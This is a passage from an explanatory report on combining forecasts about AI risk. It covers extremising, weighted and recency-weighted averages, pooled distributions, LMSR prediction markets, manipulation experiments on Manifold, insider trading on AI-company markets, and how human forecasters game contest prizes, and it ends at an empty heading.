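An organiser who extremises a forecast of AI extinction therefore has to choose a prior, and panelists who disagree about the risk are likely to disagree about the prior too. The 0.035% is also lower than four of the five forecasts it came from, and nothing in the panel's answers justifies being so much more confident than its members are.

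#### Evidence from 14 datasets

Wang and colleagues compared the plain mean with the log-odds formula, using an α of 2, on 14 sets of yes-or-no questions. Seven sets came from the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from experiments by Prelec and colleagues on subjects such as state capitals and artworks. The Brier scores are on the doubled scale, where always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

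| Source | Questions on which the majority was right | Brier score, plain mean | Brier score, extremised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 sets) | 90–96% | 0.11–0.21 | 0.07–0.12 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3 sets) | 86–92% | 0.14–0.21 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Prelec and colleagues (7 sets) | 58–76% | 0.33–0.48 | 0.36–0.68 |

Extremising beat the plain mean in all seven tournament datasets and did worse in all seven of the others. Prelec and colleagues had deliberately chosen many misleading questions. When most of a crowd shares a mistake, extremising pushes the combined forecast further towards it. The formula also averages log odds instead of probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extremising, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

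Experts also tend to make the same mistakes. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an analysis in which 93% of expert-elicitation studies had correlations of 0.67 or higher between experts' errors. If every pair of experts on a five-person panel had errors with a correlation of 0.67, the panel would be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent experts, by the same formula that reduced 20 AI questions to three.

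Extremising is therefore reasonable for short-term questions when panelists have researched separately and similar crowds have been too cautious. But on extinction by 2100, panelists have mostly read the same arguments, and in the XPT they spent months sharing them. The tournaments also avoided very unlikely events, so their results don't show whether a pooled 0.5% should be higher or lower.

### Giving some people more weight

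All the methods so far treat the five panelists equally. An organiser who trusts some of them more can use a weighted average, in which each forecast counts in proportion to its weight and the weights add up to 100%. The choice of weights often matters less than the choice of formula. For example, doubling the weight of the person who said 3%, from 20% to 40%, would lower the mean from 4.7% to 4.3% and raise the geometric mean of odds from 0.5% to 0.8%.

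A panel can weight its members by past accuracy, as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm did, but the most accurate people aren't always the most useful additions to a crowd. Suppose three people forecast an event at 30%, 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their mean is 60%, which gives a Brier score of 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale. Without the third person, the mean would have been 45% and the score 0.30, so including that forecast improved the score by 0.14. Without the first person, the score would have been 0.06, so including that forecast worsened it by 0.10. The second person made no difference, because that forecast equalled the average of the other two.

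These differences are called contribution scores. Budescu and Chen proposed them in 2015, as Atanasov and Himmelstein note. The organiser averages each person's scores over many resolved questions, drops people whose average is negative, and weights the rest by their average. Someone who always repeats the consensus contributes little, however accurate the consensus is.

#### Cooke's calibration questions

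Contribution scores need a history of forecasts from the same panel. Roger Cooke's classical model (1991) uses a test instead. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer perhaps ten "seed" questions about quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between her 5th and 50th, 45% between her 50th and 95th, and 5% above her 95th.

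The model then calculates the expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much as she did. It also gives her an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower, because anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range. Her weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

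The example below applies the method to two experts with ten seed questions. The information scores are invented, and the calibration scores are calculated from the counts.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four ranges | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Weight | 63% | 37% |

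Expert B was too confident, since four of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine of them. She still gets more than a third of the weight because her ranges were much narrower. If six values had fallen outside, three above and three below, her calibration score would have dropped to 0.002 and she would have had almost no influence.

An organiser could use the model for AI questions with known or imminent answers, such as benchmark scores, chip sales and data-centre power. It suits LEAP's questions about quantities better than the XPT's questions about extinction, because an expert can be well calibrated about next quarter's chip sales but unable to tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one, and ten seed questions can't test that ability.

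#### Small selected crowds

The simplest way to weight forecasters is to give the best ones equal weight and drop the rest, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein point to research suggesting that who is in the crowd may affect its accuracy more than how the organiser elicits or combines the forecasts. If so, an organiser with limited time should spend more of it on recruiting good forecasters than on refining the formula that combines their answers.

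### Choosing people who have no track record

An organiser can also select a small crowd before any question resolves. Wang and colleagues scored each forecaster by comparing her answers with other people's, using five methods that include the proxy and surrogate scores described earlier. For each question, they then averaged only the forecasts of the top-scoring 10% of the group or the top ten people, whichever was more.

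Averaged over the 14 datasets, the selected crowds' Brier scores were 0.22 to 0.23, with no significant difference between the five scoring methods. The plain mean of everyone's forecasts gave 0.29, and extremising everyone's forecasts gave 0.32. Extremising the selected crowd's forecasts made the average score slightly worse, perhaps because its members were already confident enough.

On the Good Judgment Project's questions, selecting people did about as well as extremising everyone, so an organiser who knew her crowd was good but cautious would have gained little from the extra work of selecting. Selection had the advantage of usually helping on misleading questions too. On two of Prelec and colleagues' datasets, it cut the Brier score from 0.35 to between 0.11 and 0.13.

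All five methods assume that forecasters make mistakes independently, so Wang and colleagues warn against relying on them when forecasters have discussed the questions or are computer models trained on similar data. Panelists on AI risk have usually discussed the questions, at least indirectly, by reading each other's work.

The XPT gives an example of this kind of selection on AI risk. It used reciprocal scoring, so the organisers could rank everyone by how well they predicted the two groups' forecasts. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar compares each group's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 with those of its most successful fifth.

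| Group | Everyone's median | Top fifth's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |

An organiser who kept only the panellists who best predicted other people's forecasts would have reduced the experts' figure by a factor of about 12 and the superforecasters' by a factor of about 4. If people with this skill also forecast the distant future more accurately, the lower figures deserve more trust. Nobody yet knows whether they do, and the experts' lower figure comes from only five people. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts also came from predicting their fellow superforecasters, not from predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts among themselves. The ranking may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the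 superforecasters' views, which tend to be sceptical about AI risk.

### When equal weights are safer

Unequal weights make averaging less effective at cancelling out people's errors. Suppose five panelists are equally good and make independent errors. If the organiser gives one of them 60% of the weight and the others 10% each, the expected squared error of the average doubles, as if the panel had shrunk from five people to two and a half. These weights would beat equal weights only if the favoured person's expected squared error were less than 38% of each of the others'.

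A short record rarely shows a difference that large. Suppose the true probability is 70% on every question, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 80%. After 20 resolved questions, the worse forecaster still has almost a one-in-four chance of having the better Brier score, and after 100 the chance is about one in nine.

The number of questions needed to make weights worthwhile depends on how much the panelists differ in skill. Wang and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 15 forecasts, but still found little benefit in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where people had answered an average of about 28 to 37 questions each. In one of its three datasets, every selected crowd did slightly worse than the plain mean. Selecting from a small panel is also risky. In the three datasets with only 20 or 25 people, choosing ten of them improved the forecasts in one, made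 them worse in another, and hardly changed them in the third.

A sensible compromise is to move only part of the way from equal weights to the weights that the forecasters' track records suggest, and the organiser can use the reliability of those records to decide how far. With the Good Judgment Project's figures, a record of seven questions has a reliability of about 0.5. Someone on a five-person panel whose results would justify 60% of the weight should then get 40%, halfway between 60% and an equal share of 20%. If she has answered 20 AI questions that provide only as much information as three independent ones, the reliability is 0.3 and she should get 32%. On a new panel nobody has a record, so everyone should get equal weight.

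### Giving recent forecasts more weight

On open platforms, the organiser also has to decide what to do with old forecasts. Someone who gave an AI system a 10% chance of passing a test may never update that forecast after a new model nearly passes. Metaculus therefore gives recent forecasts more weight in its median.

To find a weighted median, the organiser lists the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order until she reaches half of the total. Suppose a forecast's weight halves every month, the three lowest forecasts in the example are three months old, and the forecasts of 3% and 20% are from today. Each old forecast then has a weight of 1/8, and each new one has a weight of 1. The total is 2.375, and the running sum passes half of that at the fourth forecast, so the weighted median is 3%, compared with an ordinary median of 0.4%.

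Giving more weight to recent forecasts improves the combined forecast if the three people with older forecasts would have raised their estimates after hearing the latest news, but distorts it if they have seen the news and still believe what they said. Recency is a good guide on a question about next month's benchmark results, where a forecast can be out of date within days. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 should rarely change much in three months, and the people who return most often may be those who find the subject most alarming. Platforms can reduce the problem by asking people to confirm old forecasts, so that a forecast isn't treated as out of date just because nobody has changed it.

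### Combining whole distributions

When panelists give several percentiles for a quantity, the organiser can combine their whole distributions instead of only their medians. LEAP fits a curve to each expert's answers and averages the curves. Murphy and colleagues describe the result as the distribution predicted by the average expert. It is wider than a typical expert's distribution because it also includes the disagreement between experts.

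The total variance of this pooled distribution is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between their central estimates. Suppose two experts forecast what share of work hours AI will assist. One expects 10% and the other 50%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within their forecasts is 100 and the variance between them is 400, so disagreement makes up 80% of the total. Across all the LEAP questions that asked for percentiles, 49% of the variation was within individuals' forecasts and 51% was between them.

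The survey asked what share of new American drug sales in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert's middle range ran from 10% to 43%, while the pooled distribution's ran from 8% to 54%. A planner who looked only at the median expert's range would underestimate how high the panel as a whole thinks the share could be.

Pooling distributions in this way is a form of the plain mean, so it also keeps unusual views in the result and assumes that each expert is equally likely to be right. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* found that an equal-weight average of experts' distributions was much wider than the distribution the same experts agreed on after discussion. The narrower distribution is better only if the experts learned something from the discussion.

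Murphy and colleagues also use averages for questions with several possible answers, because averages always add up to 100% and medians may not. For example, if three people give three scenarios 60%, 30% and 10%; 10%, 60% and 30%; and 30%, 10% and 60%, the median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%. On LEAP's question about the speed of AI progress, the average for the rapid scenario was 23% and the median was 20%, so readers comparing LEAP's results with other surveys need to know which one is reported.

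### When a panel has two camps

Combining forecasts into a single number can produce a forecast that hardly anyone holds. In the example with the two experts, the average forecast is that AI will assist 30% of work hours. A policymaker who relied on that average would plan for an outcome that both experts think they can nearly rule out.

The XPT's organisers reported separate medians for experts and superforecasters. Medians suited the tournament because its forecasts of extinction ranged over many orders of magnitude and included some obvious mistakes. A few answers of 50% could have determined a group's mean, and a few answers of one in a billion could have pulled down its geometric mean. Separate medians also showed that the two groups disagreed. A single median of all 117 people would mostly have reflected the views of the superforecasters, who outnumbered the AI experts by three to one.

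The median is well protected against one absurd answer, but when a panel is divided, it can change suddenly if the organiser invites more people from one side. If the organiser of the five-person panel recruits two more people who both say 20%, the median rises more than sevenfold, from 0.4% to 3%. The mean roughly doubles, from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the geometric mean of odds triples, from 0.5% to 1.5%.

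Adding a panel's medians for separate risks doesn't reliably give its median for the total risk. The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural diseases, and other natural causes add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Some of the gap may reflect causes that the organisers didn't list, and the figures for diseases came from a separate survey. But medians can produce such a gap even when each forecaster's own estimates are consistent, because the person in the middle on AI may be far from the middle on nuclear war.

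When panelists agree, their combined forecast may have a smaller error only because the outcome was easier to forecast. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examined this with a group of AI models that forecast investment returns. The average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the models disagreed least and 21.1 points in the quarter where they disagreed most. But a forecast of no change had nearly the same errors, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The models disagreed more about prices that went on to move further, and their agreement was not a sign of skill. Human panels may behave differently, but an organiser can easily run the same test by checking whether her panel's agreement predicts how much it beats a simple baseline, as well as how large its error is.

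A divided panel's forecasts are more useful to a policymaker if the organiser reports how many panelists are on each side of the threshold for a decision. Suppose a safety measure would be worth adopting only if the risk of extinction from AI were above 1%. The measure is worth adopting according to the mean and the trimmed mean of the five forecasts, but not according to the median or either version of the geometric mean. Two of the five panelists put the risk above 1% and three put it below, and the policymaker can see from the full list that one of the two put it at 20%.

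## How reliable is the price in a market with few traders?

Trading in a prediction market combines people's beliefs into a price, so the organiser doesn't have to choose between a mean and a median. But the price is informative only if people will bet against it when they think it is wrong. A thin market has so few traders, or so little money, that a single participant can move the price. A price of 30% in such a market may be one person's opinion, or an offer that nobody has looked at for weeks.

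### Why an order book needs a crowd

Polymarket and Kalshi match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the highest offer to buy a yes share is 30 cents and the lowest offer to sell one is 60 cents. The midpoint is 45 cents, which implies a probability of 45%, but it may be that no trader believes that. A trader who did would expect to lose money by accepting either offer, so she would have no reason to trade.

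A trader could post her own offer and wait, but waiting is risky. If she offers to sell yes shares at 60 cents and an AI company then announces something that makes the event certain, the first person to read the news will buy from her, and she will lose 40 cents on each share. The longer she expects to wait for an ordinary buyer, the greater this risk. Traders can reduce it by offering worse prices or by not posting offers, but this makes the market less attractive to everyone else.

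The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) that traders who only want to make money should be suspicious of anyone who wants to bet with them, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one person knows something about an AI company's plans, and everyone else knows that they themselves don't. Nobody should accept her offers, so her knowledge never affects the price. Real markets avoid this because many people trade anyway, perhaps from overconfidence or to show off their expertise, but a new market on an obscure question may not attract them.

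### A trader that always quotes a price

Hanson's solution is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated trader that will always buy or sell. The organiser, or operator, pays for its losses. For a yes-or-no question, it calculates

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

where Y and N are the numbers of yes and no shares it has sold, and b is a number that the operator chooses in advance. The cost of a trade is the amount by which it increases C. The price of the next tiny fraction of a yes share is

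e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and the prices of yes and no always add up to 1.

Suppose b is 100 and each winning share pays $1. Before anyone trades, Y and N are both 0, the price is 50%, and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. A trader then buys 138.6 yes shares. This raises e^(Y/b) from 1 to 4, so the price rises to 4/5, or 80%, and C rises to 100 × ln 5, or 160.9. She pays the difference, $91.6, which is about 66 cents a share because the price rose as she bought. If the event happens, she receives $138.6, a profit of $47. If it doesn't, she loses the $91.6.

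The logarithmic score gives the same amounts. Her profit is 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.5) if the event happens and 100 × (ln 0.2 − ln 0.5) if it doesn't, so the LMSR pays each trader for how much she improved on the previous forecast. The self-resolving markets described earlier use the same kind of payment. Because the logarithmic score is proper, a trader expects to profit most by moving the price to the probability she believes. If she believes 80%, she expects to gain $19.3 by moving the price to 80%, $16.7 by moving it to 70%, and $14.8 by moving it to 90%.

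Suppose a second trader now lowers the price from 80% to 60%.

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First trader (50% to 80%) | +$47.0 | −$91.6 |
| Second trader (80% to 60%) | −$28.8 | +$69.3 |
| Operator | −$18.2 | +$22.3 |

The traders' gains and losses largely cancel out. The operator's loss depends only on the opening and final prices, however many people trade. *LOPMM* (2026) gives this loss as b × ln(final price / opening price), using the prices of the outcome that occurred. For a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, the loss can't exceed b × ln 2, or about $69 in the example. With n equally priced outcomes, the limit is b × ln n, so a market on which of ten companies will lead a ranking could cost the operator up to about $230.

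The limit on the operator's loss is higher when a market opens at a low price. If she opens a market on an AI catastrophe at 1%, she could lose as much as $460.5. But if she believes the 1%, her expected loss is at most $5.6. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that an operator who believes her opening prices expects to lose at most b times their entropy, a measure of how uncertain they are.

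### Choosing b

The liquidity parameter b determines how much money it takes to move the price. All the markets in the table open at 50%.

| b | Price after someone spends $20 on yes | Cost of moving the price to 80% | Operator's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | $9.2 | $6.9 |
| 100 | 59% | $91.6 | $69.3 |
| 1,000 | 51% | $916 | $693 |

If b is too small, the price jumps to whatever the last trader believed. If it's too large, well-informed people may not have enough money to move the price, or may not want to risk that much. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) models this trade-off mathematically. In its model, a larger b leaves the price further from where the traders would have settled without the automated trader, but the price settles after fewer trades. The best value therefore depends on how many trades the operator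 expects, which she usually doesn't know when the market opens.

A larger b also gives people more reason to do research. When b is 100 and the price is 50%, someone who discovers the answer for certain can earn at most about $69, which wouldn't pay for a day of an AI researcher's time. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, argues that b should reflect how important the question is. It also notes that the operator pays for the information even though everyone can read the price.

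Platforms that let users create their own markets have mostly chosen other formulas. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) attributes this partly to the difficulty of choosing b for thousands of questions. Manifold uses a version of the constant-product rule, in which the automated trader holds both yes and no shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If it starts with 100 of each, spending $20 on yes moves the price from 50% to 59%, as it would in an LMSR with b at 100.

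### Markets compared with polls

In its third season, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned 664 people to an order book and 679 to an LMSR market, both with play money. Atanasov and colleagues report that the LMSR market was more accurate on 147 questions, with an average Brier score of 0.211 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.245 for the order book (p = 0.02). The LMSR's advantage tended to be larger on questions with fewer traders, although this relationship was weak. It was also larger soon after a question opened, and the two markets were almost equally accurate just before questions resolved.

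In the fourth season, the project compared LMSR markets with polls in which people forecast in teams and an algorithm combined their answers. The table shows average Brier scores on 136 questions, again on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Crowd | LMSR market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

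The polls were slightly more accurate in both crowds, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Choosing better forecasters made a larger difference, improving the scores by about a fifth in both markets and polls, even though the elite crowds were less than a third the size of the others.

The polls' small lead seems to have come mostly from the algorithm's weighting and extremising. With a plain average, the ordinary forecasters' poll scored 0.228, slightly worse than their market. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the polls' extremising formula to the superforecasters' market prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156. The prices had not been extreme enough, perhaps because b was too high. The project had set b at 250 for every question, so a trader who bought 100 shares at an opening price of 50% moved the price only to 60%.

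The comparison has two limitations for AI questions. First, returning superforecasters could choose between the market and the poll, and 85 of 107 chose the poll, so the two elite crowds may have differed in skill. Second, the results don't show how accurate a market would be with ten traders and a closing date in 2040. Although the LMSR was designed for thin markets, even the elite market had 122 traders, and half of the questions across the project's four seasons lasted less than 82 days.

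An organiser with only a few dozen good forecasters has somewhat better evidence for using a poll than for using a market. When Atanasov and colleagues averaged the forecasts of two superforecaster teams (24 to 28 people), the Brier score was 0.176, compared with 0.166 for all ten teams. They couldn't run the same test on the market, because traders respond to each other's prices and would have behaved differently in a smaller group.

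### Contracts that pay in 2040

Distant closing dates distort prices even if every trader is well informed. At 4% interest, 58 cents in the bank in 2026 grows to a dollar by 2040. If an exchange pays no interest on the money it holds, a share that is certain to pay a dollar in 2040 is worth about 58 cents in 2026.

This lowers the value of "no" shares as well as "yes" shares, so it doesn't simply make every price 42% too low. Someone has to put up a full dollar for each pair of "yes" and "no" shares. If everyone agrees that an event has a 50% chance, a "yes" share and a "no" share are worth 29 cents each, so nobody would pay a dollar for the pair. The table shows how far the price can be from the traders' shared belief before anyone who plans to hold shares until 2040 could profit by correcting it.

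| Probability everyone believes | Buying yes pays only if the price is below | Buying no pays only if the price is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 43% |
| 10% | 6% | 48% |
| 50% | 29% | 71% |
| 90% | 52% | 94% |

The price of an event that everyone considers 1% likely could therefore stay at 20% for years. To push it down, traders would have to pay 80 cents for a "no" share that is almost certain to pay a dollar in 2040, and they would earn more by keeping the money in a bank. Two people with different beliefs could still trade with each other, but both would expect to earn more than the bank pays only if their probabilities were at least 73 percentage points apart.

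Traders can sell before 2040, so a sceptic might buy "no" shares if she expects the price of "yes" shares to fall next month. The price then depends partly on what traders expect other traders to pay. An exchange could reduce the distortion by paying interest on the money it holds.

Having to tie up money seems to affect prices even over a few weeks. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, studied Polymarket questions with up to ten possible outcomes, each with its own order book. They found that, among questions equally far from resolution, the more outcomes a question had, the further its prices summed above 100%. The effect was largest 7 to 30 days before resolution, when a trader correcting the prices would have had to lock up money for longest, and smallest on the final day.

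This problem is more serious for extinction contracts. A yes share is worthless to its owner, for the reason given earlier. A no share on extinction by 2100 will pay a dollar in any future where its owner is alive to collect, so at 4% interest it is worth about 5.5 cents in 2026. Neither value depends on how likely the trader thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 50% has the same financial reasons to trade as someone who puts it at 0.1%, so the price can't be used to tell which of them is right. If the price in such a market is plausible, it is because people trade for reasons other than profit.

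### How much money AI markets attract

Total trading on an exchange is a poor guide to its AI markets because much of it is on sport. The prices in a single market are more informative. In the Polymarket market on Anthropic's flotation described earlier, a yes share and a no share in one valuation band cost 105.6 cents together, but the pair was certain to pay only a dollar. A trader who agreed with the displayed probability would therefore have lost money on average by buying either share.

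That market had several bands, which adds to the cost of trading. Zang and colleagues calculated the cost of buying a yes share in every possible outcome of 16,036 Polymarket events, a package that is certain to pay a dollar. Their estimates imply that the package cost about 10 cents more for an event with ten outcomes than for one with two. Almost all of this increase came from the gap between buying and selling prices, and there was no clear increase when the latest trade on every outcome had been for at least 100 shares. A forecaster who wants probabilities from such a market should therefore use the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, check that the midpoints add up to about 100%, and give little weight to prices set by tiny trades.

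Most Manifold markets are much smaller. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 of them, many about AI, between December 2023 and April 2024. When the researchers entered, the average market had attracted 27 traders and 1,879 units of play money, worth about $19 in charitable donations. They had excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those where moving the price by five percentage points would have cost more than 200 units, or $2.

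### Can someone buy the price they want?

A company that wants its next model to look safe, or a campaigner who wants it to look unsafe, could buy shares until the market price suits them. Hanson and others have argued that this should attract traders who correct the price. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a manipulator raises the price to 80% in an LMSR market with b at 100. An informed trader who moves it back to 50% can expect to earn $22.3, which comes from the manipulator. The manipulator is in effect paying people to find out the truth, so manipulation could even make the market more accurate.

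Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in the laboratory in 2006. They paid some traders to push the price in one direction, but the other traders allowed for this and prices were no less accurate. Rasooly and Rozzi caution that laboratory markets usually consist of students trading on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn, and that researchers can run only a few of them.

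Their own experiment on Manifold gave a less reassuring result. They randomly assigned markets to three groups. In the first, they bought YES shares until the price rose by five percentage points. In the second, they bought NO shares until it fell by five points. They left the third group alone. If traders corrected such distortions, the ten-point gap between the first two groups should have disappeared.

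| Time after the trade | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The gap closed by a quarter in the first week and then much more slowly. After a week, prices had recovered by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the others. Prices recovered by 47% where Metaculus had the same question, so that traders could see an independent forecast, and by 23% elsewhere. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.10), but they fit Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which a manipulation lasts longer if traders treat the price itself as evidence.

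Play money was probably not the main reason. Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi moved the prices of 110 of these markets up or down by four points. Prices again recovered only partly over the following week. The manipulations cost about $16 each on average.

The size of the manipulation may explain much of the difference between the theory and the experiment. In the LMSR example, correcting a 30-point distortion earns an expected $22.3, but correcting a 5-point distortion earns only about 50 cents. Few people would research a question for 50 cents, and a price of 55% doesn't look suspicious. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that much larger manipulations might be less persuasive and therefore not last as long.

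A 5-point manipulation also does little harm to accuracy on most questions. After a week, the average price was still about 3.7 points from where it would otherwise have been. If the original price was right, this adds only 0.0014 to the expected Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. But on a question about catastrophe, an error of four points can turn a 1% forecast into a 5% forecast.

Raising a low price is also much cheaper than lowering it again. In an LMSR market with b at 100, moving the price from 1% to 5% costs $4.1. Someone who thinks 1% was right would have to spend $160.9 on "No" shares to move it back, and would make $4.1 if the event doesn't happen. That is a return of less than 3%, while the same money in a bank would grow by 73% if the question resolves in 2040. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that resolved after 2025 from this experiment, partly because such questions are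 less typical of other platforms, and noted that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. Their results may therefore understate the problem for long-term questions about AI risk.

An operator can make manipulation more expensive by raising b, but her largest possible loss rises in proportion. Averaging the price over a week protects against a brief spike but not against distortions that last for 60 days. A cheaper precaution is to publish an independent forecast beside the price, along with how much money it would take to move the price by five points. Readers could then tell whether one person with $20 could have caused a change, which matters more if other forecasters are copying the price.

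### Employees who already know

An employee of an AI company may know when it will release a model while everyone else is guessing. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the person or describe the trades.

Tech Times also summarised a *WIRED* investigation in which the analytics firm Unusual Whales examined Polymarket's public trading record. The firm identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all on events related to OpenAI. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. After the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, another new account made more than $16,000 by betting that he would return as chief executive, and then stopped trading.

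These patterns don't prove that the traders were insiders. With enough accounts betting on a company's announcements, some new ones will win large sums by luck, and those are the ones analysts notice. Zang and colleagues cite a study of Polymarket's whole record, 588 million trades worth $67 billion, which concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the profits of the biggest winners. But that study covered every subject. Insiders could be rare across the exchange but common in markets on model releases, where hundreds of employees may know the answer.

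#### How companies and exchanges have responded

OpenAI updated its rules to ban employees from using confidential information to bet on Polymarket and Kalshi, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds, and found that few had explicit rules about prediction markets as of March 2026. Google declined to comment, although someone appeared to have bet on its 2025 list of popular searches with advance knowledge of the results.

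Kalshi has reported suspicious trading to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets. ABC News reported in *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) that by June the exchanges were trying to curb insider trading under pressure from Congress. In October, Scripps News reported in *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) that Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly picked an unlikely candidate for the White House job. A few days later, its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argued that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). He has a commercial interest in that view, and a public record of trades reveals an insider only if someone can connect the account to a person.

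#### Do insiders make prices better?

For someone who only wants an accurate forecast, insiders are the most useful traders. If an employee knows that a model will be released on Tuesday and buys until the price reaches 95%, everyone who reads the price is better informed. But this information may come too late to be useful. The bets on OpenAI's browser came only hours before the announcement, when hardly anyone could still have changed their plans. Policymakers would learn more from earlier trading on a laboratory's unpublished test results.

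Insiders profit at the expense of the people who trade with them. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, one trader in ten knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. In a standard model of market-making that Zang and colleagues build on, someone who posts offers on an order book has to sell yes shares at 55 cents and buy them at 45 cents just to break even. If four traders in ten know the outcome, the prices have to be 70 and 30 cents. People without inside knowledge then have little reason to trade, so the price no longer reflects what they know. This matters most for questions about the long-term effects of AI, where employees may know no more than anyone else.

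A market maker that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) keeps quoting prices no matter how many insiders are trading, because its operator has accepted a limited loss in exchange for information. So in Zang and colleagues' model, when an order book and an LMSR offer the same contract, well-informed traders go to the LMSR. But ordinary traders can still lose money to insiders there, and may leave.

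Insiders can also influence the events they bet on. An employee who has bet that a model won't be released by June might delay it, and another who has seen alarming test results could profit by keeping them secret until she has finished buying. Insiders are less tempted to do this in a small market with low stakes, but they also have less reason to reveal what they know.

A company could instead run an internal market, where employees can use what they know without taking outsiders' money. But the prices then become confidential. Atanasov and colleagues cite Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who said concerns about sensitive data were a key reason Google stopped one of its prediction-market projects. They suggest that using a small, select group of forecasters would reduce the risk of leaks.

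## How can participants game scores, rankings and identities?

Someone who manipulates a market has to put money at risk, but a participant in a contest, on a leaderboard or on an anonymous panel can often gain from a dishonest forecast without risking any. The participant may not think of the forecast as dishonest if the rules reward it.

### Prizes for first place

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if forecasters want the best expected score, but most contests pay only the people at the top. Suppose a forecaster and her rival both believe that an event is 80% likely, and the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 80%, they tie. If she reports 90% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which is four times in five, although her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.17. Her rival can reason the same way and report 95%. At least one of them can gain by changing their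 forecast unless both report 100%, in which case the organiser can't tell that they believe 80%.

With more entrants, the highest forecast always wins a one-question contest if the event happens, and the lowest always wins if it doesn't. If ten people's forecasts range from 60% to 95%, the eight in between can't win.

Some forecasters choose their entries to finish high in the rankings. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, runs a yearly contest to predict American college basketball games. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modelled both who would win each game and what his competitors would submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

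The incentive to distort forecasts weakens as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament of five questions about quantities, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others under Metaculus's scoring rule. When she was honest, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, only slightly above the 9.7% expected by chance. Misstating her uncertainty on two questions raised this to 17.3%. After roughly ten questions, distorting one gained her much less.

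A contest about AI may need far more than ten questions. If every question depends on how fast AI progresses, someone who thinks fast progress is 60% likely can forecast as if it were certain, and she will beat all the cautious entrants 60% of the time.

Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and after a first round with little discussion, the organisers required each participant to publish at least three comments. Sempere and Lawsen heard from one top-ten forecaster who said they now commented less, especially in tournaments with prize money. Paying a group for its combined accuracy would remove this reason for secrecy.

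#### Awarding the prize by lottery

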